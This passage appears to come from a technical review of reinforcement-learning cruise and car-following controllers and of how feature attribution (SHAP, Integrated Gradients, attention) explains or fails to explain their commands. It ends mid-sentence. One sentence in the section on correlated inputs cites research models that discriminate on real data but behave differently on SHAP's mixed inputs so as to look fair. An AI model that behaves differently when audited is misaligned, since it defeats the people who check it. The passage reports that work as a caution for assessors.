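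The comparison somewhat favours the optimiser, which knows the whole route in advance. If the TD3 controllers had only LongiControl's 150 m preview, part of the 8% difference comes from the optimiser's better information. Svedlund and colleagues also left TD3 at its standard settings, after an automated search had found nothing consistently better. Dohmen and colleagues had argued for reinforcement learning because nobody knows the whole route once other road users are on it, and a track without traffic does not test that argument. The driving hardly differed. The clearest difference was around the 400 m mark, where the optimiser's car slowed down earlier.

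### Following another car

A controller that follows another vehicle needs a different reward. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives its reward from the way people drive, using 1,341 stretches of car-following recorded on a motorway near San Francisco on one afternoon in April 2005. The reward adds a safety term and a headway term and subtracts a comfort term, all with equal weight.

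- The safety term depends on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Below 7 seconds it equals log(time to collision / 7), so it is about −0.3 at 5 seconds and about −1.9 at 1 second, and it falls without limit as a crash approaches. Above 7 seconds it is zero.
- The headway term depends on how many seconds the car is behind the vehicle ahead. It follows a curve fitted to the recorded drivers and peaks at about 0.65 for a headway of roughly 1.3 seconds.
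- The comfort term is the square of the jerk, divided by 3,600.

Squaring the jerk avoids the weakness of the LongiControl penalty. Reaching 3 m/s² of braking in one step gives a penalty of 0.25, while spreading the change over ten steps gives a total of 0.025.

The headway term also has a weakness, because it rewards the controller for following more closely. On the fitted curve, a headway of 1 second scores about 0.57 and a headway of 2 seconds about 0.38. Yet Zhu and colleagues note that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds, and that several American driver-training programmes consider it difficult to follow safely at less than 2. The reward reproduces the habits of Californian commuters in heavy traffic. A car that tailgates at exactly the speed of the vehicle ahead also avoids the safety term, because the gap isn't closing, and loses only the headway points.

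The network takes the car's speed, the gap and the relative speed, passes them through one layer of 30 units and returns an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². It has about 150 weights, compared with about 68,000 in the LongiControl actor described in the first section. Because it has only three inputs, an engineer could plot the entire policy, with one chart for each speed.

In simulation, the policy drove more cautiously than the recorded human drivers. Time to collision fell below 5 seconds in about 8% of its drives, against nearly 35% of theirs. Its headway always stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while theirs ranged from 0 to 6, and its largest jerks were about half as large. However, the vehicle ahead only repeated its recorded movements, and the simulated car carried out every command instantly. The test drives also came from the same 45 minutes and the same 500 m of road as the training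 drives, so the good results show little more than that the policy copes with other drivers there.

### A learned policy against a calculated one

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established alternative to learned cruise controllers. Every tenth of a second, a computer uses a model of the car to calculate the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds. It applies the first command, then starts again with new measurements. An engineer can inspect the model, the cost formula and the planned sequence.

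In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) gave both methods the same task, simple car model and objective. The car had to stay one second behind a vehicle moving at constant speed, and the objective penalised gap error, commanded acceleration and jerk equally. The learned policy had three inputs and two layers of 64 units, and it trained in 37 minutes on a desktop computer. Lin and colleagues benchmarked both methods against the best plan for the whole drive, calculated in one go.

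| Starting situation | Gap error at the start | Learned policy: cost above benchmark | MPC: cost above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal following, inside the training range | Up to 5 m either way | 5.8% | Less than 0.1% in either direction |
| Another car cuts in, outside the training range | 10 to 20 m too close | 17.2% | 0.0% |

Each row averages 75 starting situations. Within the cut-in tests, the learned policy did worse the further the starting gap was from any in its training. Lin and colleagues compare this to fitting a curve to data, which becomes less accurate the further the curve extends past the last data point. The 17.2% is a rise in cost, not a direct measure of collisions. But cut-ins are among the most dangerous situations for a cruise controller, and the training had left them out. Lin and colleagues could have included them, but anyone making a safety case would still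 have difficulty knowing which other situations were missing.

MPC can also perform much worse after a small change, in this case to how far ahead it plans. In one test, its cost was 2.2% above the benchmark when it planned 2.8 seconds ahead, but 1,370% above when it planned 2.7 seconds ahead. With a five-second plan, MPC took 182 seconds of computing in that test, compared with 0.7 seconds for the learned policy.

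Leaving the training range sometimes does less harm. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation of a Californian motorway in which learned controllers smoothed the traffic. The researchers had trained them with 10% of cars automated and a speed limit of 5 m/s at the end of the road. The controllers still saved fuel at other shares of automated cars and at other limits, without being told the limit. Those changes altered the traffic around the car, but many of the resulting gaps and speeds had probably occurred in training. Lin's policy, by contrast, had never been trained on the gap left by a car that cuts in 15 m too close.

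### Real cars respond late

Many simulated cars, including those of Dohmen and Zhu, reach the commanded acceleration instantly. A real car needs time to measure and respond, and its engine takes a moment to build up force. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on an ideal car and then added a 0.2-second delay and the sluggish response of a petrol engine. With these changes, the controller kept correcting but no longer settled at the right distance. At 30 m/s, its gap swung between 0.22 m too short and 0.73 m too long, though an error of that size is harmless in itself.

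Lin and colleagues fixed this by increasing the network's inputs from two to five, adding the car's actual acceleration and the recent commands it had not yet carried out. The controller then came close to the best possible result, but it needed a larger network and 50% more training. Its behaviour is also harder to explain, because some of its inputs are now its own earlier commands. A truthful explanation of why it is braking might partly be that it had just commanded the car to brake.

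The evidence is mixed on whether learned controllers cope worse than others when the car differs from the model. Lin and colleagues also compared their learned policy with MPC on a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius, including its delay, its switches between battery and engine, and its limited power. Over three standard driving cycles, MPC's total penalty was between 7.5% and 52.2% higher than the learned policy's. Svedlund and colleagues, however, found that learning without a model was more fragile than estimating a model first. In their example, an ignored lag of 0.01 seconds increased the response time from 0.22 to 2.97 seconds without a model, but only to 0.31 seconds with an estimated one.

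The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Svedlund and colleagues used a servo motor with a linear controller as their example, and slowed the controller until it met a fixed stability margin. Lin and colleagues measured the average cost of car-following and set no such margin. They also used a basic form of MPC and left out hard constraints (limits the controller may never break), because nobody could guarantee that deep RL would obey them. Handling such limits is one of MPC's main attractions.

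In the most aggressive driving cycle, the learned policy came up to 2.2 m closer to the car in front than it should have, compared with up to 1.2 m for MPC. It still had the lower cost because it drove more smoothly, and jerk and distance have equal weight in the cost formula. An assessor who saw only the cost would therefore have picked the controller with the less safe gap.

Researchers are still working on moving learned controllers from simulated to real cars. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) sets up a simulated car-following test that varies the vehicle's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip. These change in ordinary use, for example when the car carries a heavy load or it starts to rain.

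### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project put controllers trained by reinforcement learning into 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. According to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), it was the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. The project aimed to reduce stop-and-go waves, in which drivers brake and speed up again for no visible reason and the disturbance travels backwards through traffic. A car that leaves some room and slows down gently can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for both that car and the ones behind it.

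The cars were partially automated and controlled only their speed. Jang and colleagues describe two kinds of learned controller, one that commands acceleration and one based on the car's adaptive cruise control. They trained the controllers in a one-lane simulator built around drives they had recorded on the same motorway. A lead vehicle repeats a recorded drive, the learning car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers, who tend to make traffic waves worse, follow the learning car. This meant the team did not have to calibrate a model of the whole motorway. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related design that uses the speed and distance of the vehicle in front as inputs, together with information about traffic further ahead.

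The learned policy was only part of the system. A central server ran a speed planner, designed by engineers, that sent target speeds to the cars, which did not communicate with one another. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes the result as an enhancement of the test cars' standard adaptive cruise control. When such a car slows down, the cause may be the learned policy, the planner's target or the cruise control, and an explanation of the policy covers only the first.

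The planner's information was also old and coarse. It came from a commercial service that averages speeds across all lanes and stretches of 500 to 800 m, with a delay of about three minutes. A car at 100 km/h covers 5 km in that time. "It slowed down because traffic ahead was slow" could therefore correctly explain the controller's decision even if the traffic ahead was not slow.

Reported savings vary with the setting. In simulations using recorded drives with many stop-and-go waves, Lichtlé and colleagues saved over 15% of fuel with 4% of the cars automated. In a simulated bottleneck, Jang and colleagues improved fuel economy by 0.9% to 8.2%, depending on the learned controller and planner version. For the road trial, brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars, but this figure calls for caution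 because it comes from a third-party summary of the Berkeley team's own account. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models* adds that the project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of its energy models, which estimate consumption from how a car moves. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) still regards the benefit of smoothing real traffic on a large scale as largely an open question.

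All these figures concern fuel and traffic flow. They show that a learned policy can work in real cars on a public motorway, inside a system designed around it. However, they do not measure how often the policy would give a dangerous command, and a short trial with 100 cars could hardly do so.

Smoothing a stop-and-go wave does not require a learned controller. On 16 November, in the same month as the trial, one Toyota RAV4 drove the same motorway in the morning rush hour with a hand-written controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that the car locally dissipated a wave, based on roadside cameras that tracked the surrounding vehicles. Jang and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 21 people drove in a circle until waves formed. One car then switched to a hand-written rule with four zones, from stopping when the gap was very short to holding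 a chosen speed when it was long. Fuel consumption fell by 20 to 40%. An engineer can tell from such a rule why the car slowed down, so a manufacturer that chooses a neural network instead should be able to show what the network does better.

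## What has feature attribution shown about learned speed control?

Feature attribution is the main method researchers have used to find out why a learned speed controller slows a car down. The results so far mostly match common sense. A lower speed limit ahead or a nearby vehicle reduces the controller's command. One study also found two programming errors this way. But there are few studies, nearly all done in simulation, and nobody seems to have checked whether attribution would reveal that a controller had learned to drive dangerously.

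### Dividing the credit between two inputs

A hypothetical cruise controller has two inputs, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. In ordinary traffic, with a long gap that isn't shrinking, its command is 0.1. A moment later, the gap is short and shrinking fast, and the command is −0.7. How much of this 0.8 drop is due to the gap, and how much to the closing speed?

An engineer could change one input at a time and note the command:

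| | Gap not shrinking | Gap shrinking fast |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Short gap | −0.1 | −0.7 |

If the gap changes first, the command falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so the gap is credited with −0.2 and the closing speed with the remaining −0.6. If the closing speed changes first, it is credited with only −0.1 and the gap with −0.7. The order matters because this controller brakes hard only when both inputs are bad. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all possible orders, here −0.45 for the gap and −0.35 for the closing speed.

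Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 for a problem in cooperative game theory, where players who have earned a profit together need to divide it. For input i the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the command when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half. The second bracket is the change in the command when input i is added to S.

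Liessner and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only division that has three properties. The shares add up to the whole (efficiency), inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate shares (linearity). Textbooks usually add that an input with no effect gets nothing. These rules make sense for dividing a profit fairly, but a fair share may not be what an accident investigator needs to know.

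### From Shapley values to SHAP

A neural network can't run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a definition. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) keeps the actual values of the inputs in S, takes the rest from reference states, which are other states the car has been in, and averages the resulting commands. One objection to the method is that some of these combinations may never occur on a road.

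When no input has its actual value, the result is the average command over the reference states. This is the base value, and the SHAP values account for the difference between it and the actual command:

command = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

In the invented example, 0.1 − 0.45 − 0.35 = −0.7. Each SHAP value is therefore one feature's share of the difference between the command and the average command over the reference states. If the engineer had taken the reference states from dense traffic, where every gap is short, SHAP would have attributed little of the braking to a short gap.

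*On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022), which applies SHAP to a model of how people merge into traffic, lists three properties of SHAP values. Local accuracy is the additivity just described. Missingness means an absent input gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share doesn't fall.

Seven inputs can form 128 sets, so with 1,000 reference states, an exact calculation would take 128,000 runs of the network for each decision. A desktop computer could do this in seconds for a network as small as the LongiControl actor, but the number of sets doubles with each added input, so researchers normally approximate. Saulières distinguishes Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets and works with any model, from DeepSHAP, which works only with neural networks. DeepSHAP runs the network on the actual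 state and on a reference state, compares the output of every unit, and traces the difference back layer by layer from the command to the inputs. It is fast, but its values can differ from the exact ones because it simplifies how inputs interact inside the network.

### One controller on one route

Liessner and colleagues trained their controller with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor-critic algorithm described in the first section. They then ran the trained actor on a new random route and recorded every state and command. They built an explainer from the actor and the recorded states, apparently with DeepSHAP, since they cite the method DeepSHAP builds on. The explainer produced seven SHAP values for each recorded state.

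The RL-SHAP diagram plots each input along roughly 800 m of road. The curves are red where the input raised the command, blue where it lowered it, and grey where it made little difference. The diagram is meant to show effects that develop over time, which are hard to recognise from single decisions.

In one decision examined in detail, the car is at 270 m, travelling at 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) under a limit of 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), and it accelerates as hard as it can.

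| Contribution | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Speed, 21.7 m/s | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Previous acceleration, 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| Current limit, 33.3 m/s | +1.45 | 0.84 |
| The four inputs about upcoming limits, together | +0.16 | 1.00 |

Liessner and colleagues conclude that the car is accelerating fully mainly because of the high limit. That seems right, but the −0.78 for speed needs some care. The car is 42 km/h below the limit, and a driver would call that a reason to accelerate. The driver's reason is a comparison between the speed and the limit, which SHAP has to divide between two inputs. For a simple rule such as

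command = c × (limit − speed)

the share of the limit is c × (limit − average limit), and the share of the speed is c × (average speed − speed), with both averages taken over the reference states. A negative share for speed can therefore just mean that the car is going faster than it did on average along this route. Together, the speed and the limit contribute +0.67, which is closer to what the driver means.

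The sign of a share also doesn't show whether the car speeds up, because holding a steady speed in LongiControl requires a positive command. The base value of 0.08 may be little more than the average command needed to overcome air and rolling resistance. If an input raises the command from −0.05 to 0.05, its curve turns slightly red, but the car may still be slowing down.

The example's speed limit of 120 km/h is also outside LongiControl's published range of 20 to 100 km/h. Liessner and colleagues don't state the range they used. They write that they tested on the same kind of route as in training, and avoided random test inputs because these could include combinations the controller wasn't trained on. Their version of the simulator therefore most likely had a higher maximum. If it didn't, their main example explains a decision in a situation the controller wasn't trained for.

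### Reading the whole route

Over the first 70 m, the car's low speed raises the command strongly, and the effect fades as its speed approaches the limit. At about 250 m the limit rises to 33.3 m/s, and the current limit starts to raise the command. Around 300 m the car is approaching a lower limit, and the distance to it accounts for most of the reduction in the command. The previous acceleration acts like inertia. If the car was already accelerating, this input raises the next command a little, which Liessner and colleagues connect to the penalty for jerk.

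This agrees well with the reward function and, at least for this route, would somewhat reassure an engineer who feared that the controller reacted to lower limits only after passing the sign.

Two of their other interpretations are less secure. They infer from the change of colour between low and high speeds that the controller tries to keep a particular average speed. But under the simple rule above, the share attributed to speed changes sign exactly at the average speed of the reference states, whatever the rule's target speed. The explainer's reference states came from this same drive, so the change of colour may show little more than how fast the car happened to travel.

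They also conclude that the second upcoming limit hardly matters, because its two curves are mostly grey. But the test route never had two changes of limit within the 150 m preview, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 m and the value of that limit was a copy of the first. If an input has the same value in every reference state as in the state under study, replacing it changes nothing, and its share is zero whatever the network would do with other values. The grey curve for the distance therefore can't show that the controller ignores a second limit. On a road where the limit drops from 100 to 70 and then to 50 km/h within 150 m, the same input might matter a great deal.

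At 270 m the controller commanded full acceleration, with no change of limit within its preview. By around 300 m, little more than a second later, the approaching lower limit was already reducing the command. A driver who could see further ahead would probably have accelerated less. To correct this, an engineer would need to extend the preview, but the SHAP values wouldn't show this because they only divide credit among inputs the controller has.

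Liessner and colleagues demonstrated the method on one trained controller and one route. They did not check the SHAP values against the effects of changing the inputs, or have engineers or drivers try the diagrams. They mention that Rizzo and colleagues had earlier applied SHAP to a learned traffic-light controller and reported some unintuitive explanations. Liessner and colleagues' own results contain none, but a single well-behaved controller gave them little chance to find any.

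### Following one car

Cui and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to the car-following controller mentioned in the first section. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* summarises the experiment. The controller's five inputs are the gap between the two cars and two velocity components for each car. The summary describes the second component for the car in front as longitudinal, but it appears from the notation to be the sideways speed. The reward has terms for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision.

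Cui and colleagues calculated each input's average influence on each of the controller's three commands. The car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them mattered most for all three, and the other two inputs had little effect. In their summary, they conclude that engineers could remove those two inputs to simplify the controller. They also expect such rankings to help engineers adjust the reward function, but the summary does not mention anyone doing so.

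The ranking is believable, since a controller that ignored any of the top three inputs could hardly follow a car. Removing the other two is riskier than the ranking suggests. When one car follows another in the same lane, neither moves sideways much, so the average influence of sideways speed will be small even if the network responds strongly to it. Yet sideways speed could be the earliest sign that a car is cutting in. The learned policy of Lin, McPhee and Azad did markedly worse than a calculated one on cut-ins outside its training range.

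A ranking by average size also doesn't show the direction of an input's influence. A controller that accelerated as the gap shrank could have the same three inputs at the top. To see the direction, an engineer has to plot an input's SHAP values against the input itself. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a learned controller of industrial air compressors, alongside an overall ranking and a breakdown of single decisions. Its scatter plots show whether an input's influence rises steadily, levels off or reverses, which helps engineers judge whether the controller has learned something physically plausible. For car-following, the obvious plot would be the gap's SHAP value against the gap in metres. The SHAP value should become more negative as the gap shrinks, and any range of gaps where it doesn't would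 be worth testing.

The same five researchers have since published another paper on explaining this kind of controller, *An Explainable Q-Learning Method for Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Q-learning estimates the return of every available command and picks the one with the highest estimate.

### A cruise controller with 162 inputs

Highway controllers have to deal with several vehicles and lanes at once. In *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver* (2022), Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk studied two learned controllers at the automotive supplier Aptiv. One chooses manoeuvres such as changing lanes, and the other, a cruise controller, sets the acceleration while the car stays in its lane. The cruise controller's 162 input numbers describe the car, the vehicles around it and the shape of the road. Calculating its exact Shapley values was infeasible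 because these inputs have about 6 × 10⁴⁸ possible subsets.

They used Integrated Gradients, a method that compares the actual state with one chosen baseline state. It moves from the baseline x′ to the actual state x in small steps along a straight line, measures at each step how steeply the output F responds to each input, and adds up the results:

share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

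As with SHAP, the shares add up to the difference between two outputs, here the output for the actual state and the output for the baseline. The baseline was an empty three-lane highway with the car at the maximum legal speed and not accelerating, so each share helps explain why the command differs from the one on an open road. That comparison is clearer than one with the average of a particular drive, and probably more natural for a cruise controller.

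Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk thought single decisions were too narrow a basis for judging a controller, so they recorded 3.5 hours of simulated driving with the cruise controller. They then looked for correlations between the inputs, each input's share of the attribution, and the controller's commands. Five specialists in AI for automated vehicles had reviewed what the attributions should look like.

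As the specialists expected, the positions of other vehicles received slightly more credit when the car was braking, and the car's own acceleration received more credit when the commanded acceleration was higher, though they would have expected acceleration to receive a larger share overall. The credit given to another vehicle's position correlated only weakly with speed, although the specialists had assumed that position should matter more at higher speed, when a given gap is more dangerous. One scatter plot for the cruise controller also contained at least three separate patterns, and the analysis did not establish what caused them.

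Such mismatches may mean that the controller is wrong, or that it uses a valid relationship the specialists hadn't thought of, as Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk acknowledge. The weak correlation between speed and the credit for position suggests testing the controller with the same gap at 60, 90 and 120 km/h. If the car brakes equally hard each time, the concern is justified.

### Attention weights and SHAP values can disagree

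Some networks contain attention weights that appear to explain their decisions. *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) describes a controller that operates both the pedals and the steering and includes an attention layer. The layer compares the car's own data with that of each of six neighbouring vehicles and gives every vehicle a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network combines the vehicles' data in these proportions. Each set of weights is called a head, and a network can have several.

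In the ten seconds before a lane change, the vehicle ahead in the target lane received more weight the closer it was. In one change to the left, that vehicle's weight rose as the car prepared to move and peaked during the manoeuvre, while the weight of the vehicle ahead in the original lane fell. A human driver's attention would probably shift similarly.

However, the attention weights show only which vehicle's data entered the calculation most heavily, not whether its speed or its position mattered, or whether it made the car brake or accelerate. Wan and colleagues also ran a causal analysis and found links between the car and the vehicles in its target lane, and some links they consider spurious. The analysis used correlations between the attention weights, so it did not test what would happen if one of those vehicles were absent. An engineer could test this in a simulator by deleting the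 vehicle and running the decision again.

Adding an attention layer also seems to have made the driving less safe. Wan and colleagues compared controllers with one, two and four attention heads to a plain network over 100 simulated drives. The attention controllers generally spent more of their time less than one second from a collision than the plain network did. The two-head version was the most cautious of them, but the plain network still kept the largest minimum time to collision. The comparison is small and depends on how the researchers trained each network, but an assessor would still have to weigh the added risk against the benefit of being able to explain the controller.

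The reward function has a problem that attention weights would be unlikely to reveal. The reward is zero when the time to collision is below 0.2 seconds, and also when the speed is below 20, presumably in metres per second. A car that sensibly slows to 15 m/s behind a queue therefore gets the same reward on that step as a car about to crash.

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations* (Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2023) examines both attention weights and SHAP values for one controller in the same simulator, highway-env. *Designing an Interpretability Analysis Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL) Agents* (Bellotti) describes the study's software, which plots these values over a whole drive, frame by frame, or as statistics over many drives.

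Attention was concentrated on the area close to the car, whereas SHAP assigned most of the importance to the distance along the road to the second-closest vehicle, followed by the third-closest. Bellotti and colleagues attribute this difference to the network's structure, in which attention is only the first layer and deeper layers make the decision. They regard taking account of vehicles farther away as useful anticipation.

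This result makes it risky to treat attention weights as reasons for a network's decisions, as Wan and colleagues do. The weights may be a better guide in their network, which has a different design, but they did not compare them with another measure. The anticipation is also questionable. A speed controller that depended mainly on the second-closest vehicle would need careful testing on roads with only one other vehicle, even though good drivers also look past the car in front.

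### Which faults came to light

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk report two definite errors. The first appeared in a scatter plot, where the car's sideways position ran from −2 to 0, although the software should have scaled it to between −1 and 1. The second was in the code that joined parts of the network. One group of inputs had zero attribution in every sample, which led the researchers to discover that those inputs never reached the decision. They corrected the code, and the controller's performance improved.

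These were real defects, and the second would have been hard to notice by watching the car, because a network can learn to drive fairly well without some of its inputs. But both were programming mistakes, not faulty behaviour that the controller had learned in training. A simple plot of the input values would have shown the scaling error without attribution.

Bellotti and colleagues found that, near the end of a simulated drive, their controller failed to overtake the last two vehicles ahead. They suggest that it lacked further vehicles ahead to use as a reference. This fits the credit that the attribution gave to the second- and third-closest vehicles, and it is the best example so far of attribution helping to explain a driving controller's mistake. The explanation is still tentative, and the failure delayed the car without endangering anyone. The drives had already shown that the car did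 not overtake, so the attribution added only a possible cause.

An input may therefore get no credit for any of several reasons. In Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk's network, the lack of credit pointed to a broken connection, while on the LongiControl route the input never changed. *ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP to learned players of simple video games, one of which chose the same action throughout and had negligible attributions for every input. A speed controller stuck on one command would produce similar results. An engineer can usually find out which reason applies by changing the input by hand and running the network again.

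A learned fault can also leave the attributions untouched. Suppose a faulty version of the simple rule is

command = c × (limit + 10 km/h − speed)

If air resistance is ignored, this car settles at 10 km/h above every limit. With the same reference states, its SHAP values for speed and limit are identical to those of the correct rule, because the extra 10 km/h changes only the base value. If the reference states come from each car's own drive, even the base values are nearly equal, since the faulty car's average speed is also about 10 km/h higher. The ordinary speed curve would show the speeding immediately.

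Liessner and colleagues, two of whom had worked on LongiControl, could also have run their method on that project's faulty controllers, such as the one with the symmetrical penalty and the early version that ignored speed limits. They could then have asked an engineer to pick out the faulty controllers from the coloured diagrams, without seeing the speed curves. The version that ignored the limits should be easy to identify, because the current limit would receive almost no credit. The one with the symmetrical penalty slowed down for lower limits, as the good controller did, so their diagrams might look similar.

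## Can a feature attribution be trusted as the reason for a command?

Suppose a speed controller follows a rule that anyone can read:

command = 0.05 × (limit − speed)

The car is travelling at 20 m/s and the limit is 30 m/s, so the command is 0.5. Two engineers explain this command with SHAP, which measures each input's contribution relative to an average over reference states. One uses reference states from a drive through town, where the average speed is 15 m/s and the average limit is 20 m/s. The other uses states from a motorway drive, where the averages are 25 and 33 m/s.

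| | Town drive | Motorway drive |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share of the limit | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| Share of the speed | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Command | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns are correct attributions for the same command, from the same controller in the same situation. In the first, the car accelerates because the speed limit is high, and its speed counts against accelerating. In the second, it accelerates because its speed is low, and the limit counts against accelerating.

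The signs differ because, for this kind of rule, each share depends on how far the input is from its average. A limit of 30 m/s is above the town average and below the motorway average, so its share changes sign. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the same result for any linear rule with independent inputs in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

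An assessor who receives a SHAP diagram therefore needs to know which drives supplied the reference states, the average of each input across those states, and the base value. Without these, a red or blue curve has no definite meaning. The manufacturer should choose the reference states before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the set that gives the most reassuring picture.

### Compared with what?

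According to Kumar and colleagues, SHAP explains why the model gave this output instead of its average output. They object that the average may not match any situation a person would expect. A controller that brakes hard half the time and accelerates hard the other half has an average command near zero, which it may never give.

Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, have a good reply to this. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, so the engineer can choose a reference state that represents the alternative. To explain braking before a 60 km/h sign, the reference could be the same car at the same speed on a stretch without the sign. Only the inputs that differ between the two situations can then receive credit. This works well for a single decision, as long as the engineer names the comparison, but less well for a diagram of a whole route, because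 no single reference suits every moment of the drive.

### Inputs that move together

SHAP mixes actual and reference values, which can produce unlikely states. If the car is doing 30 m/s with a 60 m gap, and the reference state comes from a traffic jam, one mixture has the car doing 30 m/s with a 4 m gap. Other mixtures are impossible. If the next speed limit on a LongiControl road is 120 m away, and the distance to the second limit is taken from a reference state where it was 80 m, the second limit is nearer than the first.

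The network still returns a command for these mixtures, and the command affects the shares. But training included few or none of them, so an explanation of ordinary driving depends partly on how the network extrapolates to situations that never arise. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed that this can be exploited. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on SHAP's unrealistic mixtures, and so looked fair. There is no sign of a carmaker doing anything similar, but an assessor who relied on attributions alone could not rule it out.

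The alternative, called the conditional method, fills in the missing inputs only with values that occur together with the known ones. At 30 m/s, it would take the gap from other moments at about 30 m/s. The method that mixes values freely is called marginal or interventional. The conditional method avoids impossible mixtures, but it needs a second model of how the inputs are related, which can be wrong. The conditional method can also credit an input that the network never uses. If short gaps usually occur with high closing speeds, it can credit closing speed even when the network uses only the gap.

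Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and marginal versions a catch-22. Some researchers welcome indirect credit because it can expose a model that discriminates through a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Merrick and Taly regard it as a paradox and prefer the marginal version, which never credits an unused input. Their preference seems right for a developer looking for faults in a speed controller. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk found their broken connection because a group of inputs had zero attribution throughout. A conditional method might have given those inputs some credit and hidden the error.

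Two inputs that carry the same value cause a further problem. On a LongiControl road with only one change of limit ahead, the second upcoming limit is a copy of the first. Suppose the controller brakes, lowering its command by 0.6, only if the car is fast and a lower limit is ahead. Applying Kumar and colleagues' formulas for the conditional version gives these shares:

| | Limit counted as one input | Limit counted as two inputs |
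|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Next limit | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Second limit | not counted | −0.1 |

The car brakes the same way in both cases, but when the limit appears twice, its total share of the attribution falls from half to a third, and speed looks like the main cause. In the marginal version, the split depends on which copy the network happened to learn to use, so two controllers could drive identically on every road where the copies agree and still have different attributions.

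One remedy is to attribute a command to groups of inputs instead of individual inputs, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. The paper proves that individual attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. In a speed controller, the gap and closing speed would naturally form one group, and the upcoming speed limits and their distances another. An engineer would no longer see how credit is divided within each group, but that division is the part of the attribution that depends most on arbitrary choices.

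### Crediting the cause behind an input

Gap and closing speed also affect each other, since a car that closes quickly soon has a short gap. An engineer might therefore want to credit the closing speed for part of the braking that the short gap produced, and causal Shapley values do this. The engineer first specifies which inputs influence which others. When the method fixes one input at its actual value, it lets the inputs that depend on it adjust, so the fixed input also gets credit for its indirect effects.

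Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared the two approaches in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*. They trained a network in simulation to control a robot arm that moves a lever to a chosen angle, using DDPG, the algorithm that Liessner and colleagues used for speed control. The network has eight inputs, including three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. They then ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes and explained three moments in which the arm pushed, grasped or pulled the lever.

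Marginal SHAP assigned most of the credit to the two distances. While the arm was pulling, they accounted for more than half of the total for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP shifted much of the credit to the joint angles, which determine where the gripper is and which Remman and colleagues had placed earlier in the causal order. They consider the causal version closer to human intuition because the network controls the joints.

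But the order itself caused some of the change. The software required them to place the target angle somewhere in the order, although it influences no other input, and to list the joints as influencing the gripper, which they say is not necessarily true. At the moment of grasping, causal SHAP gave the lever's current angle the lowest credit overall, which they found curious because the arm needs the lever's position. They did not test whether either version of SHAP predicted what the network would do if an input changed.

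In car-following, the causal order would be harder to choose because speed changes the gap, and the controller changes the speed in response to the gap. The method allows an engineer to group such inputs as mutually dependent, but then no causal order determines how to divide the credit between them. The two versions also suit different people. A crash investigator may want to know that a high closing speed led to the short gap, while a developer repairing the network needs to know which input the network responded to.

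### What a share cannot establish

A positive share for the gap seems to suggest that a longer gap would raise the command further. It need not. Here are two controllers whose only input is the gap:

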